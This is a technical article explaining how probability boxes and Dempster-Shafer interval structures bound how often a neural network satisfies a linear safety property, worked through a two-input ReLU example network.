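# Probability boxes for bounding how often a neural network satisfies a safety property

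## The question and the running example

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove by computation that a trained network has a stated property. Unlike testing, which runs the network on individual examples, verification covers every input in a region at once. Many of the properties concern safety. For instance, a network that advises pilots on collision avoidance should report no conflict when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. In probabilistic verification, the inputs are treated as random, and the goal is to determine how often such a property holds. That frequency depends on the probability distribution of the inputs, which engineers rarely know exactly.

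A probability box, or p-box, represents partial knowledge of a distribution as the set of all distributions that fit between two bounding curves. A verifier that starts from a p-box returns a lower and an upper probability that are valid for every distribution in the box. *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks* (Goubault and Putot, 2024) applies this idea to a common type of network and poses the problem in two steps. Given a network f with input x and output y = f(x), and a set of distributions for x, the first step is to compute a set of output distributions that is guaranteed to contain every distribution y can have. The second step is to use that set to bound the probability that y satisfies a linear property Hy ≤ w, where H is a matrix, w is a vector, and each row is one inequality.

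Many practical requirements fit this form. Goubault and Putot's lecture slides, *Abstraction-based verification of neural networks*, describe the ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Each network outputs a score for each of five possible advisories, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. If y1 is the score for "clear of conflict", the network gives that advisory when y1 − y2 ≤ 0, y1 − y3 ≤ 0, y1 − y4 ≤ 0 and y1 − y5 ≤ 0. The inequalities can describe either good outputs or bad ones, because if the probability of a bad output is between p and q, the probability of a good output is between 1 − q and 1 − p.

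### Three kinds of answer

Most verifiers take a set of inputs, often a box with a range for each input, and try to establish whether the property holds on the whole set, without using probabilities. The field's annual competition scores tools on whether they settle that question. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that a tool earned 10 points for proving a property or finding a valid counterexample, got nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and lost 150 points for a wrong result.

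A method can return "unknown" for two reasons. Complete methods always reach a yes or a no if given enough time, but they can run out of time because each neuron in these networks works like a switch, N neurons have 2^N settings, and the problem is NP-complete. Incomplete methods are faster because they replace the exact set of reachable outputs with a larger set of a simpler shape. If the larger set does not overlap the unsafe region, the network is safe. If it does, the overlap may be due only to the enlargement, so the method returns "unknown".

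A yes answer means that the property holds with probability 1 under every distribution on the input set. A no answer is much less informative, because a network that fails on one input in a billion gets the same answer as one that fails on half of them. Goubault and Putot mention two settings where people want a probability instead. In transport, a requirement may be that the probability of a failure within some time interval is below 0.00001. In image classification, requiring that no small perturbation ever changes the class may be too strict, and a high probability that the class stays the same may be enough.

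Probabilistic verifiers usually supply that number for one input distribution, which the user has to provide. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) give a fairness example: given a distribution over applicants, is the approval rate in a disadvantaged group at least 0.8 times the rate in the advantaged one? Each probability in that question has a single true value, but the verifier may return an interval around it because exact computation is hard. Even for uniformly distributed inputs, the problem is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, also compute a guaranteed range for the probability of safe behaviour under one distribution. The width of such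 a range comes from unfinished computation, and an algorithm like the one Boetius and colleagues propose narrows it step by step.

When what is known about the inputs allows many distributions, the true answer is a pair of numbers. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. More knowledge about the inputs can bring these two numbers closer together, but more computing time cannot. P-box verifiers and single-distribution verifiers both print an interval, so a reader who sees only the two endpoints can easily mistake one kind of interval for the other.

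### Randomness and lack of knowledge

The case for working with sets of distributions rests on the distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which is intrinsic randomness, and epistemic uncertainty, which is lack of knowledge. Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026) draw this distinction in *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*. A single quantity can involve both. For example, a sensor may output V + ε, where ε is random noise and V is known only to lie in an interval [a, b]. Goubault and Putot give this example and two others: a normal distribution whose mean and variance lie in given intervals, and a uniform distribution with uncertain end points.

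Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues warn that choosing a single distribution for the unknown part (a uniform one for V, say) can create a false sense of confidence. Even if the computation that follows is correct, its answer holds for a distribution that nobody had grounds to choose.

The cumulative distribution function (CDF) of a random quantity X is F(x) = P(X ≤ x). It rises from 0 to 1 and fixes the distribution completely. If X is uniform on [−2, 2], then F(x) = (x + 2)/4 on that range, and the probability that X is at least 1 is 1 − F(1) = 1/4. If X is instead uniform on [a, 2], where a is known only to lie between −2 and −1, that probability is 1/(2 − a). It ranges from a lower probability of 1/4 at a = −2 to an upper probability of 1/3 at a = −1, and the gap remains until someone learns more about a. If the engineer knows only that X lies in [−2, 2], then X might always equal −2 or always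 equal 2, so the lower and upper probabilities are 0 and 1.

A verifier's interval is sound if it is proven to contain the true value or, for a set of distributions, the true lower and upper probabilities. Sampling, which runs the network on inputs drawn from a distribution and counts the failures, gives a weaker result. About 300,000 draws without a failure would support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below 0.00001. But a procedure with 95% confidence can be wrong up to one time in twenty, and the claim covers only the distribution that produced the draws. Boetius and colleagues call an algorithm "probably sound" if its proofs are valid only with a preset probability, and for high-risk applications they prefer bounds that hold with certainty.

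A sound method must never return an interval that is too narrow, so it will often return one that is too wide. The gap between the interval's two ends has two parts. The first, input imprecision, exists because the input distribution is not fully known. The second, approximation error, is added by the method, and a better method could remove it. Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026) acknowledge in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation* that the original p-box method gives guaranteed bounds but is conservative, meaning that the bounds are wider than necessary. To see how much of a gap is approximation error, we need a case small enough to solve exactly.

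### The example network

A feed-forward network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer first applies an affine step, Ax + b, where x is the layer's input, A is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of constants. An activation function then acts on each entry z of the result separately. The common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The output layer often has only the affine step.

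Goubault and Putot illustrate their methods on a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. All its weights are 1 or −1, and all its constants are 0:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, x1 + x2)

y1 = h1 − h2 and y2 = h1 + h2

The input x1 lies in [−2, 2] and x2 in [−1, 1]. The output is unsafe when y1 ≤ −2 and y2 ≥ 2 both hold. In the form Hy ≤ w, the rows of H are (1, 0) and (0, −1), and w is (−2, −2), so the linear property here describes the unsafe outputs.

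The qualitative question is whether any input in the box produces an unsafe output. Goubault and Putot also ask how probable an unsafe output is in two cases. In the first, both inputs follow uniform distributions on their ranges. In the second, x1 is normal with mean 0 and a spread parameter anywhere from 0.5 to 0.66, and x2 is normal with a spread parameter of 0.33 and a mean anywhere from 0 to 1.

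Interval analysis is the simplest set-based method one can try on the qualitative question. It tracks only a lowest and a highest value for each quantity. To add two intervals, one adds their lower ends and their upper ends; to negate an interval, one swaps the ends and changes their signs; ReLU acts on each end. For this network the steps are short:

- x1 − x2 and x1 + x2 both lie in [−3, 3];
- after ReLU, h1 and h2 both lie in [0, 3];
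- y1 = h1 − h2 lies in [−3, 3], and y2 = h1 + h2 lies in [0, 6].

These ranges contain values with y1 ≤ −2 and y2 ≥ 2, so the network might be unsafe. They also contain many values that the network never produces. For example, y1 would equal −3 only if h2 were 3 and h1 were 0, but h2 is 3 only at x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, where h1 is 1. Interval analysis cannot decide the question because it bounds each hidden unit separately, even though both depend on the same two inputs.

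### The exact probabilities

Two ReLU units have four on-off settings, and within each setting the network is linear. The outputs follow directly from the signs of the two sums:

| x1 − x2 | x1 + x2 | y1 | y2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | −2·x2 | 2·x1 |
| < 0 | ≥ 0 | −(x1 + x2) | x1 + x2 |
| ≥ 0 | < 0 | x1 − x2 | x1 − x2 |
| < 0 | < 0 | 0 | 0 |

The condition y2 ≥ 2 holds exactly when x1 ≥ 1. If x1 − x2 is negative and x1 + x2 is not, then y2 = x1 + x2, which is below 2 because x1 is smaller than x2 and x2 is at most 1. The mirror-image case stays below 2 for the same reason. With both units on, y2 = 2·x1, so the condition becomes x1 ≥ 1. Conversely, any x1 ≥ 1 turns both units on (or leaves one exactly at 0), since x2 lies between −1 and 1. For x1 uniform on [−2, 2], the probability that y2 ≥ 2 is therefore 0.25.

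The same table gives the inputs for which y1 ≤ −2. When only the second unit is on, y1 is −(x1 + x2), which stays above −2. When the second unit is off, y1 is never negative. When both are on, y1 = −2·x2, which reaches −2 only at x2 = 1, the edge of the input range, with x1 at least 1. The inputs that satisfy y1 ≤ −2 therefore form the line segment from (1, 1) to (2, 1), which has probability 0 under a uniform distribution on the box. Every point on the segment is unsafe because y2 is at least 2 there, and the unsafe outputs also have probability 0.

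The example thus separates the three kinds of answer more sharply than its size would suggest. A complete set-based verifier would have to report a violation, because the input (2, 1) gives y1 = −2 and y2 = 4. Under uniform inputs the probability of that violation is 0. And someone who knows only the ranges of the inputs can exclude nothing, since a distribution could put all its weight on (2, 1) or none. The exact values for several states of knowledge are:

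| Knowledge of the inputs | P(y2 ≥ 2) | P(unsafe) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ranges | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| x1 uniform on [a, 2] with a between −2 and −1; x2 uniform on [−1, 1] | 0.25 to 0.333 | 0 |
| x1 uniform on [−2, 2]; x2 uniform on [−1, 1] | 0.25 | 0 |

The two rows with uniform distributions hold whether or not the inputs are independent. The event y2 ≥ 2 depends on x1 alone, and an unsafe output requires x2 = 1, which has probability 0 however x2 depends on x1. If a method returns wider bounds for this network when the dependence between two uniform inputs is unknown, all of the extra width is approximation error.

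Published results agree with the hand calculation. In *Probabilistic verification of neural networks*, Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda give bounds for independent uniform inputs, each divided into 1,000 intervals. Their most precise method puts the probability that y2 ≥ 2 in [0.25, 0.251] and the probability that y1 ≤ −2 in [0, 0.000003].

Their bounds on the probability that y1 ≤ −2 for normally distributed inputs, 0.00006 and 0.00011, unexpectedly exclude zero, probably because of how the tails were treated. Fitting a normal distribution into a bounded range by moving everything beyond the edge onto the edge puts some probability exactly at x2 = 1. With standard deviations of 2/3 for x1 and 1/3 for x2, that edge has probability 0.00135, and x1 ≥ 1 has probability 0.0668. Their product is about 0.00009, which is inside the published interval. Rescaling the distribution within the range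 instead would bring the exact value back to 0.

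## How a probability box describes a set of input distributions

A probability box is a pair of CDFs, a lower curve L and an upper curve U, with L(x) ≤ U(x) for every x. It represents the set of all distributions of a variable X whose CDF, F(x) = P(X ≤ x), satisfies L(x) ≤ F(x) ≤ U(x) for every x. On a graph, the upper curve lies to the left of the lower one because the CDF of a distribution concentrated on small values rises sooner. The box therefore bounds quantiles too. For example, the median of X lies between the point where U reaches 0.5 and the point where L does.

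In the example network, the input x1 is uniform on [a, 2], with a somewhere between −2 and −1. The upper curve is the CDF for a = −2, which is (x + 2)/4, and the lower curve is the CDF for a = −1, which is (x + 1)/3. At x = 1 they equal 0.75 and 0.667. Subtracting these values from 1 reproduces the exact range of 0.25 to 0.333 for the probability that x1 exceeds 1.

A box is widest when the engineer knows only the range of X. If that range is [−2, 2], U jumps from 0 to 1 at −2 and L jumps from 0 to 1 at 2, so every distribution on the range fits between them. If the engineer knows the distribution completely, the two curves coincide. Gray, Forets and colleagues (2024), in *Verified propagation of imprecise probabilities in non-linear ODEs*, choose p-boxes for their study of systems that evolve over time because p-boxes can represent both a range alone and a fully known distribution. They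 point out that an analysis that starts from ranges alone can return only 0, 1, or the uninformative interval from 0 to 1 as the probability of failure. An analysis that starts from p-boxes can return any interval between 0 and 1.

Bounds of this kind predate the term "probability box". Gray and colleagues trace them to Kolmogorov and Makarov, who bounded the CDF of a sum of random variables without knowing how the variables depend on one another. Williamson faced the same problem when doing arithmetic on random variables in the doctoral thesis *Probabilistic Arithmetic*. When a variable appears more than once in an expression, combining the terms pairwise as if they were independent gives the wrong distribution. Williamson partly solved this with a pair of bounds that require only the distribution of each variable on its own. *Probabilistic arithmetic. I* (Downs and Williamson, 1990) gives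 numerical methods for computing them.

Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues (2003) use the name "probability box" and catalogue ways to build one in *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. They call a construction rigorous if the box is certain to contain the true distribution whenever the information used to build it is correct, and best possible if no narrower box could be justified without more information. They also note that the bounds still make sense when the random process changes over time and so has no fixed distribution. For a network that will run for years, a box wide enough to cover every season's inputs therefore gives bounds that hold in every season.

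### Building a box from partial knowledge

The most direct way to describe a set of input distributions is to name a family of distributions and give an interval for each parameter. For a uniform distribution with minimum in [1, 4] and maximum in [3, 6], the upper curve is the CDF of the uniform distribution on [1, 3] and the lower curve is the CDF of the uniform distribution on [4, 6]. Ferson and colleagues use this case to show an advantage over simulation. A program that draws the minimum and maximum separately will sometimes draw a minimum above the maximum, which requires a special rule. A probability box doesn't require this rule because it is defined by its two outer curves.

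For a normal distribution with mean in [m1, m2] and standard deviation in [s1, s2], the upper curve uses mean m1, with standard deviation s2 below m1 and s1 above it. The lower curve uses mean m2, with standard deviation s1 below m2 and s2 above it. In the version of the running example where x1 is normal with mean 0, suppose the spread parameter is a standard deviation between 0.5 and 0.66. The probability that x1 is at least 1 then lies between 0.023 and 0.065, so a fairly small uncertainty about the spread makes the upper bound nearly three times the lower.

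Ferson and colleagues regard assuming a distribution family as the easiest way to get an input and the hardest to defend. They report that people, including experts, underestimate their own uncertainty, giving ranges that should miss the true value 2% of the time but miss it 20% to 45% of the time. A normal distribution also has infinite tails, which the analyst has to cut off for the computation. The choice of cutoff rarely matters in the middle of the distribution, but it can matter a good deal when checking whether a failure is rarer than one in 100,000.

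An engineer who cannot specify a distribution family may still know a few facts about the input, and classical inequalities turn these facts into bounding curves. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with mean μ is at least x with probability at most μ/x. If x1 lies in [−2, 2] and has mean 0, then x1 + 2 is nonnegative with mean 2, so x1 is at least 1 with probability at most 2/3.

A known range [m, M] and mean μ determine the full box. Suppose a distribution puts probability p at or below some point x to the left of the mean. Because the mean must equal μ, p is largest when it all sits at x and the remaining probability sits at M. Setting px + (1 − p)M = μ and solving for p gives the upper curve, U(x) = (M − μ)/(M − x), for x between m and μ. A symmetric argument gives the lower curve, L(x) = (x − μ)/(x − m), for x between μ and M.

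Cantelli's inequality uses the variance v: a quantity exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most v/(v + t²). A uniform distribution on [−2, 2] has mean 0 and variance 4/3. If only that mean and variance are known for x1, the probability that x1 is at least 1 is at most 4/7, or 0.571. Ferson and colleagues remark that people rarely know only a mean and a variance. When the mean and variance are estimated from a sample, the classical inequalities do not apply directly, and the versions that account for sampling are statements of statistical confidence.

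Knowing the shape of a distribution can tighten the bounds more than knowing its variance. Suppose the density of x1 never increases with distance from 0 in either direction. Every such distribution on [−2, 2] is a mixture of uniform distributions with one endpoint at 0, possibly with some probability at 0 itself. The probability that x1 is at least 1 is highest, at 0.5, when x1 is uniform on [0, 2].

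The probability that x1 ≥ 1 is also the probability that the network's second output y2 is at least 2, so these constructions can be compared on a question about the network:

| Knowledge of x1 | P(x1 ≥ 1) |
|---|---|
| Range [−2, 2] | 0 to 1 |
| Range and mean 0 | 0 to 0.667 |
| Range, mean 0 and variance 4/3 | 0 to 0.571 |
| Range and a single peak at 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Uniform on [a, 2], with a between −2 and −1 | 0.25 to 0.333 |
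| Uniform on [−2, 2] | 0.25 |

If several facts each give a box that is certain to contain the true distribution, the intersection of those boxes is also certain to contain it. The intersection takes the lowest upper curve and the highest lower curve at each point. If at least one box is certain to be right but it isn't known which, the envelope, which takes the outermost curves, is safe to use instead. An intersection can be wider than the facts justify. In the example, intersecting the box for mean 0 with the box for a peak at 0 gives an upper probability of 0.5 for x1 ≥ 1. But a distribution that satisfies both conditions gives that event a probability of at most 0.25, because any extra probability on the right must be balanced on the left to keep the mean at 0.

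The intersection loses information because, as Ferson and colleagues warn, a distribution can lie between the two curves and still violate the constraints that produced them. For example, the box for the range [−2, 2] and mean 0 contains its own upper curve, but the distribution with that CDF has a mean of about −1.39.

### Sensor readings

In Goubault and Putot's sensor example, a reading is V + ε, where V lies somewhere in [a, b] and ε is random noise. Let F be the CDF of the reading and G the CDF of the noise. If ε ≤ x − b, then V + ε ≤ x whatever V is, so F(x) is at least G(x − b). And V + ε ≤ x is possible only if ε ≤ x − a, so F(x) is at most G(x − a). The box is therefore bounded by two copies of the noise CDF, shifted by b and by a. Neither bound requires V to be constant or independent of the noise, so the box is valid even if V changes between readings in a way related to ε.

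Real measurements often come with a stated margin, such as 15 ± 4. A box can be built from n such readings by treating each as an interval. The upper curve rises by 1/n at each interval's left end, and the lower curve rises by the same amount at each right end. Ferson and colleagues work through a set of 15 readings with best estimates from 3 to 38 and margins from 1 to 5. Six of the best estimates are at most 15, so ignoring the margins would give a probability of 0.4 that X ≤ 15. Eight of the intervals start at or below 15 and two end at or below it, so the box puts the probability between 0.133 and 0.533.

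The same method handles readings below a sensor's detection limit. If the quantity cannot be negative, the interval for such a reading runs from 0 to the limit, so no one has to invent a value. This works only if the missing values have known bounds. When some times to failure were not observed, their box may have to extend to infinity.

### A band from n samples

The box for the 15 readings describes only those readings. If they are a sample from a larger population, another sample would have produced different curves, so the box has to widen to allow for that.

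For n samples without measurement margins, the empirical CDF at x is the fraction of samples that are at most x. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality limits how far this step curve can stray from the true CDF. If the samples are independent draws from one distribution, the probability that the two curves differ by more than h at any point is at most 2·exp(−2nh²). To allow a failure probability of α, set this expression equal to α and solve for h:

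h = √( ln(2/α) / (2n) )

For n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, ln(2/α) is 3.689 and h is 0.043. The upper curve is the empirical CDF plus 0.043, capped at 1, and the lower curve is the empirical CDF minus 0.043, cut off at 0. If a quarter of the samples of x1 are at least 1, the true probability that x1 ≥ 1 lies between 0.207 and 0.293, with 95% confidence. The inequality holds whatever the shape of the distribution.

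Ferson and colleagues build their band from exact tables of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. For 15 samples at 95% confidence, the tabulated half-width is 0.338, slightly narrower than the 0.351 given by the formula above. Applied to the 15 readings with margins, the tabulated band widens the bounds on the probability that X ≤ 15 from [0.133, 0.533] to [0, 0.871]. The readings must be independent of one another, but the errors within their margins need not be, so the bounds remain valid even if a sensor always reads slightly high, as long as the margins cover the error.

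A network usually has several inputs, and verification requires all their boxes to be correct at the same time. With five inputs, if each band has a failure probability α of 0.01, the probability that at least one fails is at most 0.05, however the inputs depend on one another. For 1,000 samples, reducing α from 0.05 to 0.01 increases each band's half-width from 0.043 to 0.051. For a single input, reducing α from 0.05 to one in a million only doubles the half-width, to 0.085.

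By comparison, halving the width takes four times as many samples. The half-width is the same everywhere, including far out in the tails. With 1,000 samples, the upper probability of any tail event is at least 0.043, even if no sample came near the tail. Reducing the half-width to 0.00001, the failure rate that Goubault and Putot mention for transport, would take about 18 billion samples. A sample-based box on its own therefore cannot show that a failure is very rare when the unsafe region lies in the tail of one input.

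Only a known range determines where the band ends outside the data. For the 15 readings with margins, Ferson and colleagues compute an upper bound of 30.3 on the population mean, assuming no value in the population exceeds the largest observed. The bound increases linearly with the assumed maximum.

Bounds computed from such a box are no longer certain. Ferson and colleagues left the theory of using statistical boxes in later calculations as an open research topic. If the verifier is sound, though, its interval contains the true probability whenever all the bands contain the true CDFs and any assumption about dependence is correct. The bands do so in at least 95% of possible samples, so the interval is right at least that often. The computation adds no further risk of error, but it doesn't remove the 5% risk from sampling. As with any sampling result, the 95% does not apply if the samples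 came from clear weather and the aircraft flies in fog.

### The probability of an event

For a single threshold x, the lower and upper probabilities of X ≤ x are the curve values L(x) and U(x), and those of X > x are 1 − U(x) and 1 − L(x).

The probability that X lies between two points is a difference of two CDF values, F(b) − F(a). To make it as large as possible, a distribution should have a CDF as low as possible at a and as high as possible at b. To make it small, the CDF should be high at a and low at b, although it can never decrease. Gray and colleagues give the resulting formulas:

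- upper probability of a < X ≤ b: U(b) − L(a)
- lower probability of a < X ≤ b: max(0, L(b) − U(a))

Each value is exact for the box because some distribution between the curves attains it. The maximum with 0 is needed because L(b) is often smaller than U(a) when the interval is short or the box is wide.

The difference F(b) − F(a) leaves out any probability concentrated exactly at a, which is called an atom. Including a in the event means replacing L(a) and U(a) with their limits from the left. This can change the bounds only if L or U jumps at a. The unsafe outputs of the example network require x2 to equal exactly 1, the upper end of its range. If only the range [−1, 1] is known, the formulas above with a = b = 1 give 0 for both bounds. But the lower curve is 0 just to the left of 1, so the correct upper probability is U(1) − 0 = 1. Atoms are common here because ReLU sends every negative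 value to exactly 0, and because some ways of truncating a distribution move the tail's probability to the edge of the range.

### What the two curves leave out

For an event with one threshold, a box built from a family of distributions gives the same probability bounds as the family, because each point on the box's two curves lies on the distribution function of some member or is a limit of such points. For an event between two thresholds, the box and the family can give very different bounds.

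If X is normal with variance 1 and a mean somewhere in [0, 1], the upper curve is Φ(x) and the lower curve is Φ(x − 1), where Φ is the CDF of the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. This box is one of the examples in the slides by Goubault and colleagues.

For the event 0 < X ≤ 1, a normal with mean 0 or mean 1 gives probability 0.341. The probability is highest when the mean is in the middle, at 0.5, where it reaches 0.383. The box gives an upper probability of Φ(1) − Φ(−1) = 0.683. Its lower probability is Φ(0) − Φ(0) = 0. A narrow interval has become a nearly useless one, before any network is involved:

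| Event | Over the normals | Over their p-box |
|---|---|---|
| X > 1 | 0.159 to 0.5 | 0.159 to 0.5 |
| −2 < X ≤ 3 | 0.976 to 0.988 | 0.954 to 0.997 |
| 0 < X ≤ 1 | 0.341 to 0.383 | 0 to 0.683 |
| 0.45 < X ≤ 0.55 | 0.035 to 0.040 | 0 to 0.418 |

The box also includes distributions that are far from normal. One follows the curve for mean 0 up to x = 0, stays flat until x = 1, and then follows the curve for mean 1. Its density is a bell curve split at the peak, with a gap between 0 and 1, so it gives the event probability 0. Another follows the curve for mean 1 for every x below 1 and then jumps to the curve for mean 0, which puts probability 0.341 on the single point x = 1. It gives the event probability 0.683. The verifier receives only the curves, and both distributions stay between them, so it cannot rule either one out.

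The same box can also exactly describe a different state of knowledge, in which V may depend on the noise. A sensor might output V + ε, where ε is standard normal and V can be anywhere in [0, 1]. The probability that the output falls in (0, 1] can then be as low as 0 or as high as 0.683. It is 0 if V is 1 whenever ε is positive and 0 otherwise. It is 0.683 under the opposite pattern, because every ε between −1 and 1 then produces an output in the interval. If an engineer is sure that V is constant, or at least independent of the noise, the probability ranges only from 0.341 to 0.383, and the rest of the width comes from using a box to express that knowledge.

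The loss is worst for narrow intervals. As the interval from 0.45 to 0.55 shrinks to the single point 0.5, its probability under every normal distribution goes to 0, but its upper probability over the box falls only to 0.383. This is the vertical gap between the curves at 0.5, and a distribution in the box can put that much probability on the single point. The same happens with a confidence band. With 1,000 samples and a half-width of 0.043, the upper probability of an interval in the middle of the input range is at least 0.086, however narrow the interval is.

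Whether this matters for a network depends on the shape of the set of unsafe inputs. Each ReLU unit can switch on or off as an input grows, so an output may enter the unsafe region and leave it again. In the example network, 2 ≤ y2 ≤ 3 holds exactly when x1 lies between 1 and 1.5. If x1 is uniform on [a, 2] with a between −2 and −1, the exact probability of this event ranges from 0.125 to 0.167. The box for x1 gives a wider range, 0.083 to 0.208. For the event y2 ≥ 2, which has a single threshold on x1, the box and the family give the same range.

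No propagation method that starts from the box alone can recover the difference, because the box contains the extra distributions. The engineer can recover most of it by splitting the interval [0, 1] for the mean into ten pieces, building a box for each piece, and computing the bounds for each box. The true mean lies in one of the pieces, so the lowest of the ten lower bounds and the highest of the ten upper bounds are valid. For the probability that 0 < X ≤ 1, these bounds are 0.316 and 0.417, instead of 0 and 0.683. This takes ten runs of the verifier for one uncertain parameter, and 100,000 runs for five parameters split the same way.

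A list of weighted intervals, the form that verifiers compute with, can also lose information when it is reduced to a p-box, just as a family of distributions can. Ferson and colleagues compare two such lists. The first gives weight 0.5 to each of the intervals [1, 3] and [2, 4], and the second gives weight 0.5 to each of [1, 4] and [2, 3]. Both lists have the same two curves. The second list guarantees a probability of at least 0.5 for values from 2 to 3, but the curves alone give a lower bound of 0 for that probability. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues accept a similar loss when they reduce their own, more detailed structures to p-boxes. The box still contains every distribution it should, but it loses the information about what happens between the curves.

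### One box for each input

Each box describes a single input. A verifier for a network with two inputs receives two boxes, but they don't show whether large values of x1 tend to occur with large values of x2. Gray and colleagues stress that this dependence between inputs also affects the result of a calculation with p-boxes. In their method, the user supplies the dependence separately as a copula, a function that joins the distributions of single variables into a joint distribution.

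The gap remains even when every box has shrunk to a single curve. Let x1 be uniform on [−2, 2] and x2 uniform on [−1, 1], and consider the probability that y2 ≥ 2 and y1 ≤ −1 both hold. From the table of on-off settings, this happens exactly when x1 ≥ 1 and x2 ≥ 0.5, and each of these conditions has probability 0.25. The probability that both hold is 0.0625 if the inputs are independent, 0.25 if x2 ≥ 0.5 exactly when x1 ≥ 1, and 0 if the two conditions never hold together.

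## Propagating weighted intervals through the network

Each hidden unit of the example network adds or subtracts the two inputs, so a verifier has to compute a box for x1 − x2, for instance, from the boxes for x1 and x2. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues point out that convolutions can do this in principle, but a closed formula is rarely available. The first method of Goubault and Putot avoids the problem by replacing each box with a finite list of weighted intervals. Each step through the network then requires only interval arithmetic and tracking the weights.

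Such a list is a Dempster-Shafer interval structure (DSI). It consists of intervals, called focal elements, with positive weights that add up to 1. A DSI can be read as a draw in two steps. The first step picks an interval at random, with probability equal to its weight. The value of X then falls somewhere inside that interval, by an unknown rule that need not be random.

Focal elements can overlap, unlike the weighted intervals of a histogram. *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* (2013), a work on bank risk that uses the same structures, treats this as the fundamental difference from ordinary probability. A single focal element with weight 1 means only that X lies in that interval. If every focal element is a single point, the weights form an ordinary discrete distribution.

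### Cutting a box into intervals

To turn a p-box with lower curve L and upper curve U into a DSI, Goubault and Putot slice it horizontally at N + 1 evenly spaced probability levels, 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. Each slice becomes one interval with weight 1/N. The i-th interval starts where the upper curve reaches (i − 1)/N and ends where the lower curve reaches i/N:

x_i = [ U⁻¹((i − 1)/N), L⁻¹(i/N) ]

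Here F⁻¹(p) is the smallest x at which F(x) is at least p. The construction is safe because every CDF in the box reaches each level no earlier than U and no later than L. For any distribution in the box, the part between the levels (i − 1)/N and i/N therefore lies inside the i-th interval.

For x1 uniform on [a, 2] with a between −2 and −1, the inverses of the upper and lower curves are 4p − 2 and 3p − 1. With N = 4, the intervals are [−2, −0.25], [−1, 0.5], [0, 1.25] and [1, 2], each with weight 0.25. They overlap because a is uncertain. If a were known to be −2, the intervals would be [−2, −1], [−1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, 2], which meet only at their ends.

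For a normal distribution, the first and last intervals are infinitely long unless the analyst cuts off the tails. Interval arithmetic then carries the cutoff through every layer.

The list converts back into a p-box in the same way as sensor readings with margins. The new upper curve rises by each interval's weight at the interval's left end, and the new lower curve rises by the same weight at its right end. Both curves are staircases that lie outside the original curves by at most 1/N. For the four intervals above, the probability that x1 ≥ 1 is between 0.25 and 0.5, while the original box gives 0.25 to 0.333. With N = 100, the result is 0.25 to 0.34.

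Goubault and Putot built their DSI analysis on *ProbabilityBoundsAnalysis.jl*, a Julia library for arithmetic on intervals, distributions and p-boxes, which gives all the focal elements of a structure the same weight. With equal weights, every probability the method returns is a multiple of 1/N, so a positive upper bound below 0.00001, the failure rate mentioned for transport, would take more than 100,000 intervals. Giving the intervals in the tail less weight would require far fewer.

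### Belief and plausibility

A DSI bounds the probability of any event, not just of events with one threshold. The belief of an event S is the total weight of the focal elements that lie entirely inside S. The plausibility of S is the total weight of those that touch S, meaning that they share at least one point with it. In symbols, with w(t) for the weight of focal element t:

Bel(S) = Σ w(t) over t ⊆ S, and Pl(S) = Σ w(t) over t ∩ S ≠ ∅

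The two-step draw explains why Bel(S) ≤ P(S) ≤ Pl(S). The value must land in S if the interval drawn first lies inside S, and cannot if that interval lies entirely outside S. If the interval only partly overlaps S, the result depends on the unknown rule for choosing a value within it, so the interval's weight counts towards the upper bound only.

The lecture slides of Goubault and Putot contain an example with six overlapping intervals:

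| Weight of each | Focal elements |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | [0.25, 1] |
| 0.2 | [−0.5, 0.5] and [1, 2] |
| 0.1 | [−1, 0.25], [0.5, 1] and [0.5, 2] |

Only [−1, 0.25] lies inside the event X ≤ 0.4, while [−0.5, 0.5] and [0.25, 1] partly overlap it, so its probability is between 0.1 and 0.6. For the event 0.5 ≤ X ≤ 1, only [0.5, 1] lies inside and every interval except [−1, 0.25] intersects it, which gives a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. Most of these intervals are wide compared with the event, so they add to plausibility much more easily than to belief.

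### Scaling, shifting and adding

In an affine step, multiplying a variable by a constant multiplies both ends of each focal element, and swaps them if the constant is negative. Adding a constant shifts both ends. Neither operation changes the weights or loses information.

Adding two variables is harder, because the result depends on how they vary together. Suppose first that X and Y are independent. The method adds every interval of X to every interval of Y and multiplies their weights. This is sound because the two intervals are drawn independently, so the probability of drawing the i-th interval of X and the j-th of Y is the product of their weights, and X + Y must then lie in the sum of those intervals.

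In the running example, let x1 be uniform on [−2, 2] and x2 uniform on [−1, 1], with two focal elements each. For x1 these are [−2, 0] and [0, 2]; for x2 they are [−1, 0] and [0, 1]. All the weights are 0.5. Changing the sign of x2 swaps its intervals, and x1 − x2 has four focal elements:

| | −x2 in [0, 1], weight 0.5 | −x2 in [−1, 0], weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 in [−2, 0], weight 0.5 | [−2, 1], weight 0.25 | [−3, 0], weight 0.25 |
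| x1 in [0, 2], weight 0.5 | [0, 3], weight 0.25 | [−1, 2], weight 0.25 |

The same pairing works for other functions of two variables if interval arithmetic can bound the function on each pair. *Approximate Interval Method for Epistemic Uncertainty Propagation using Polynomial Chaos* (2011) states the rule in this general form and also sums the weights of pairs that lead to the same interval.

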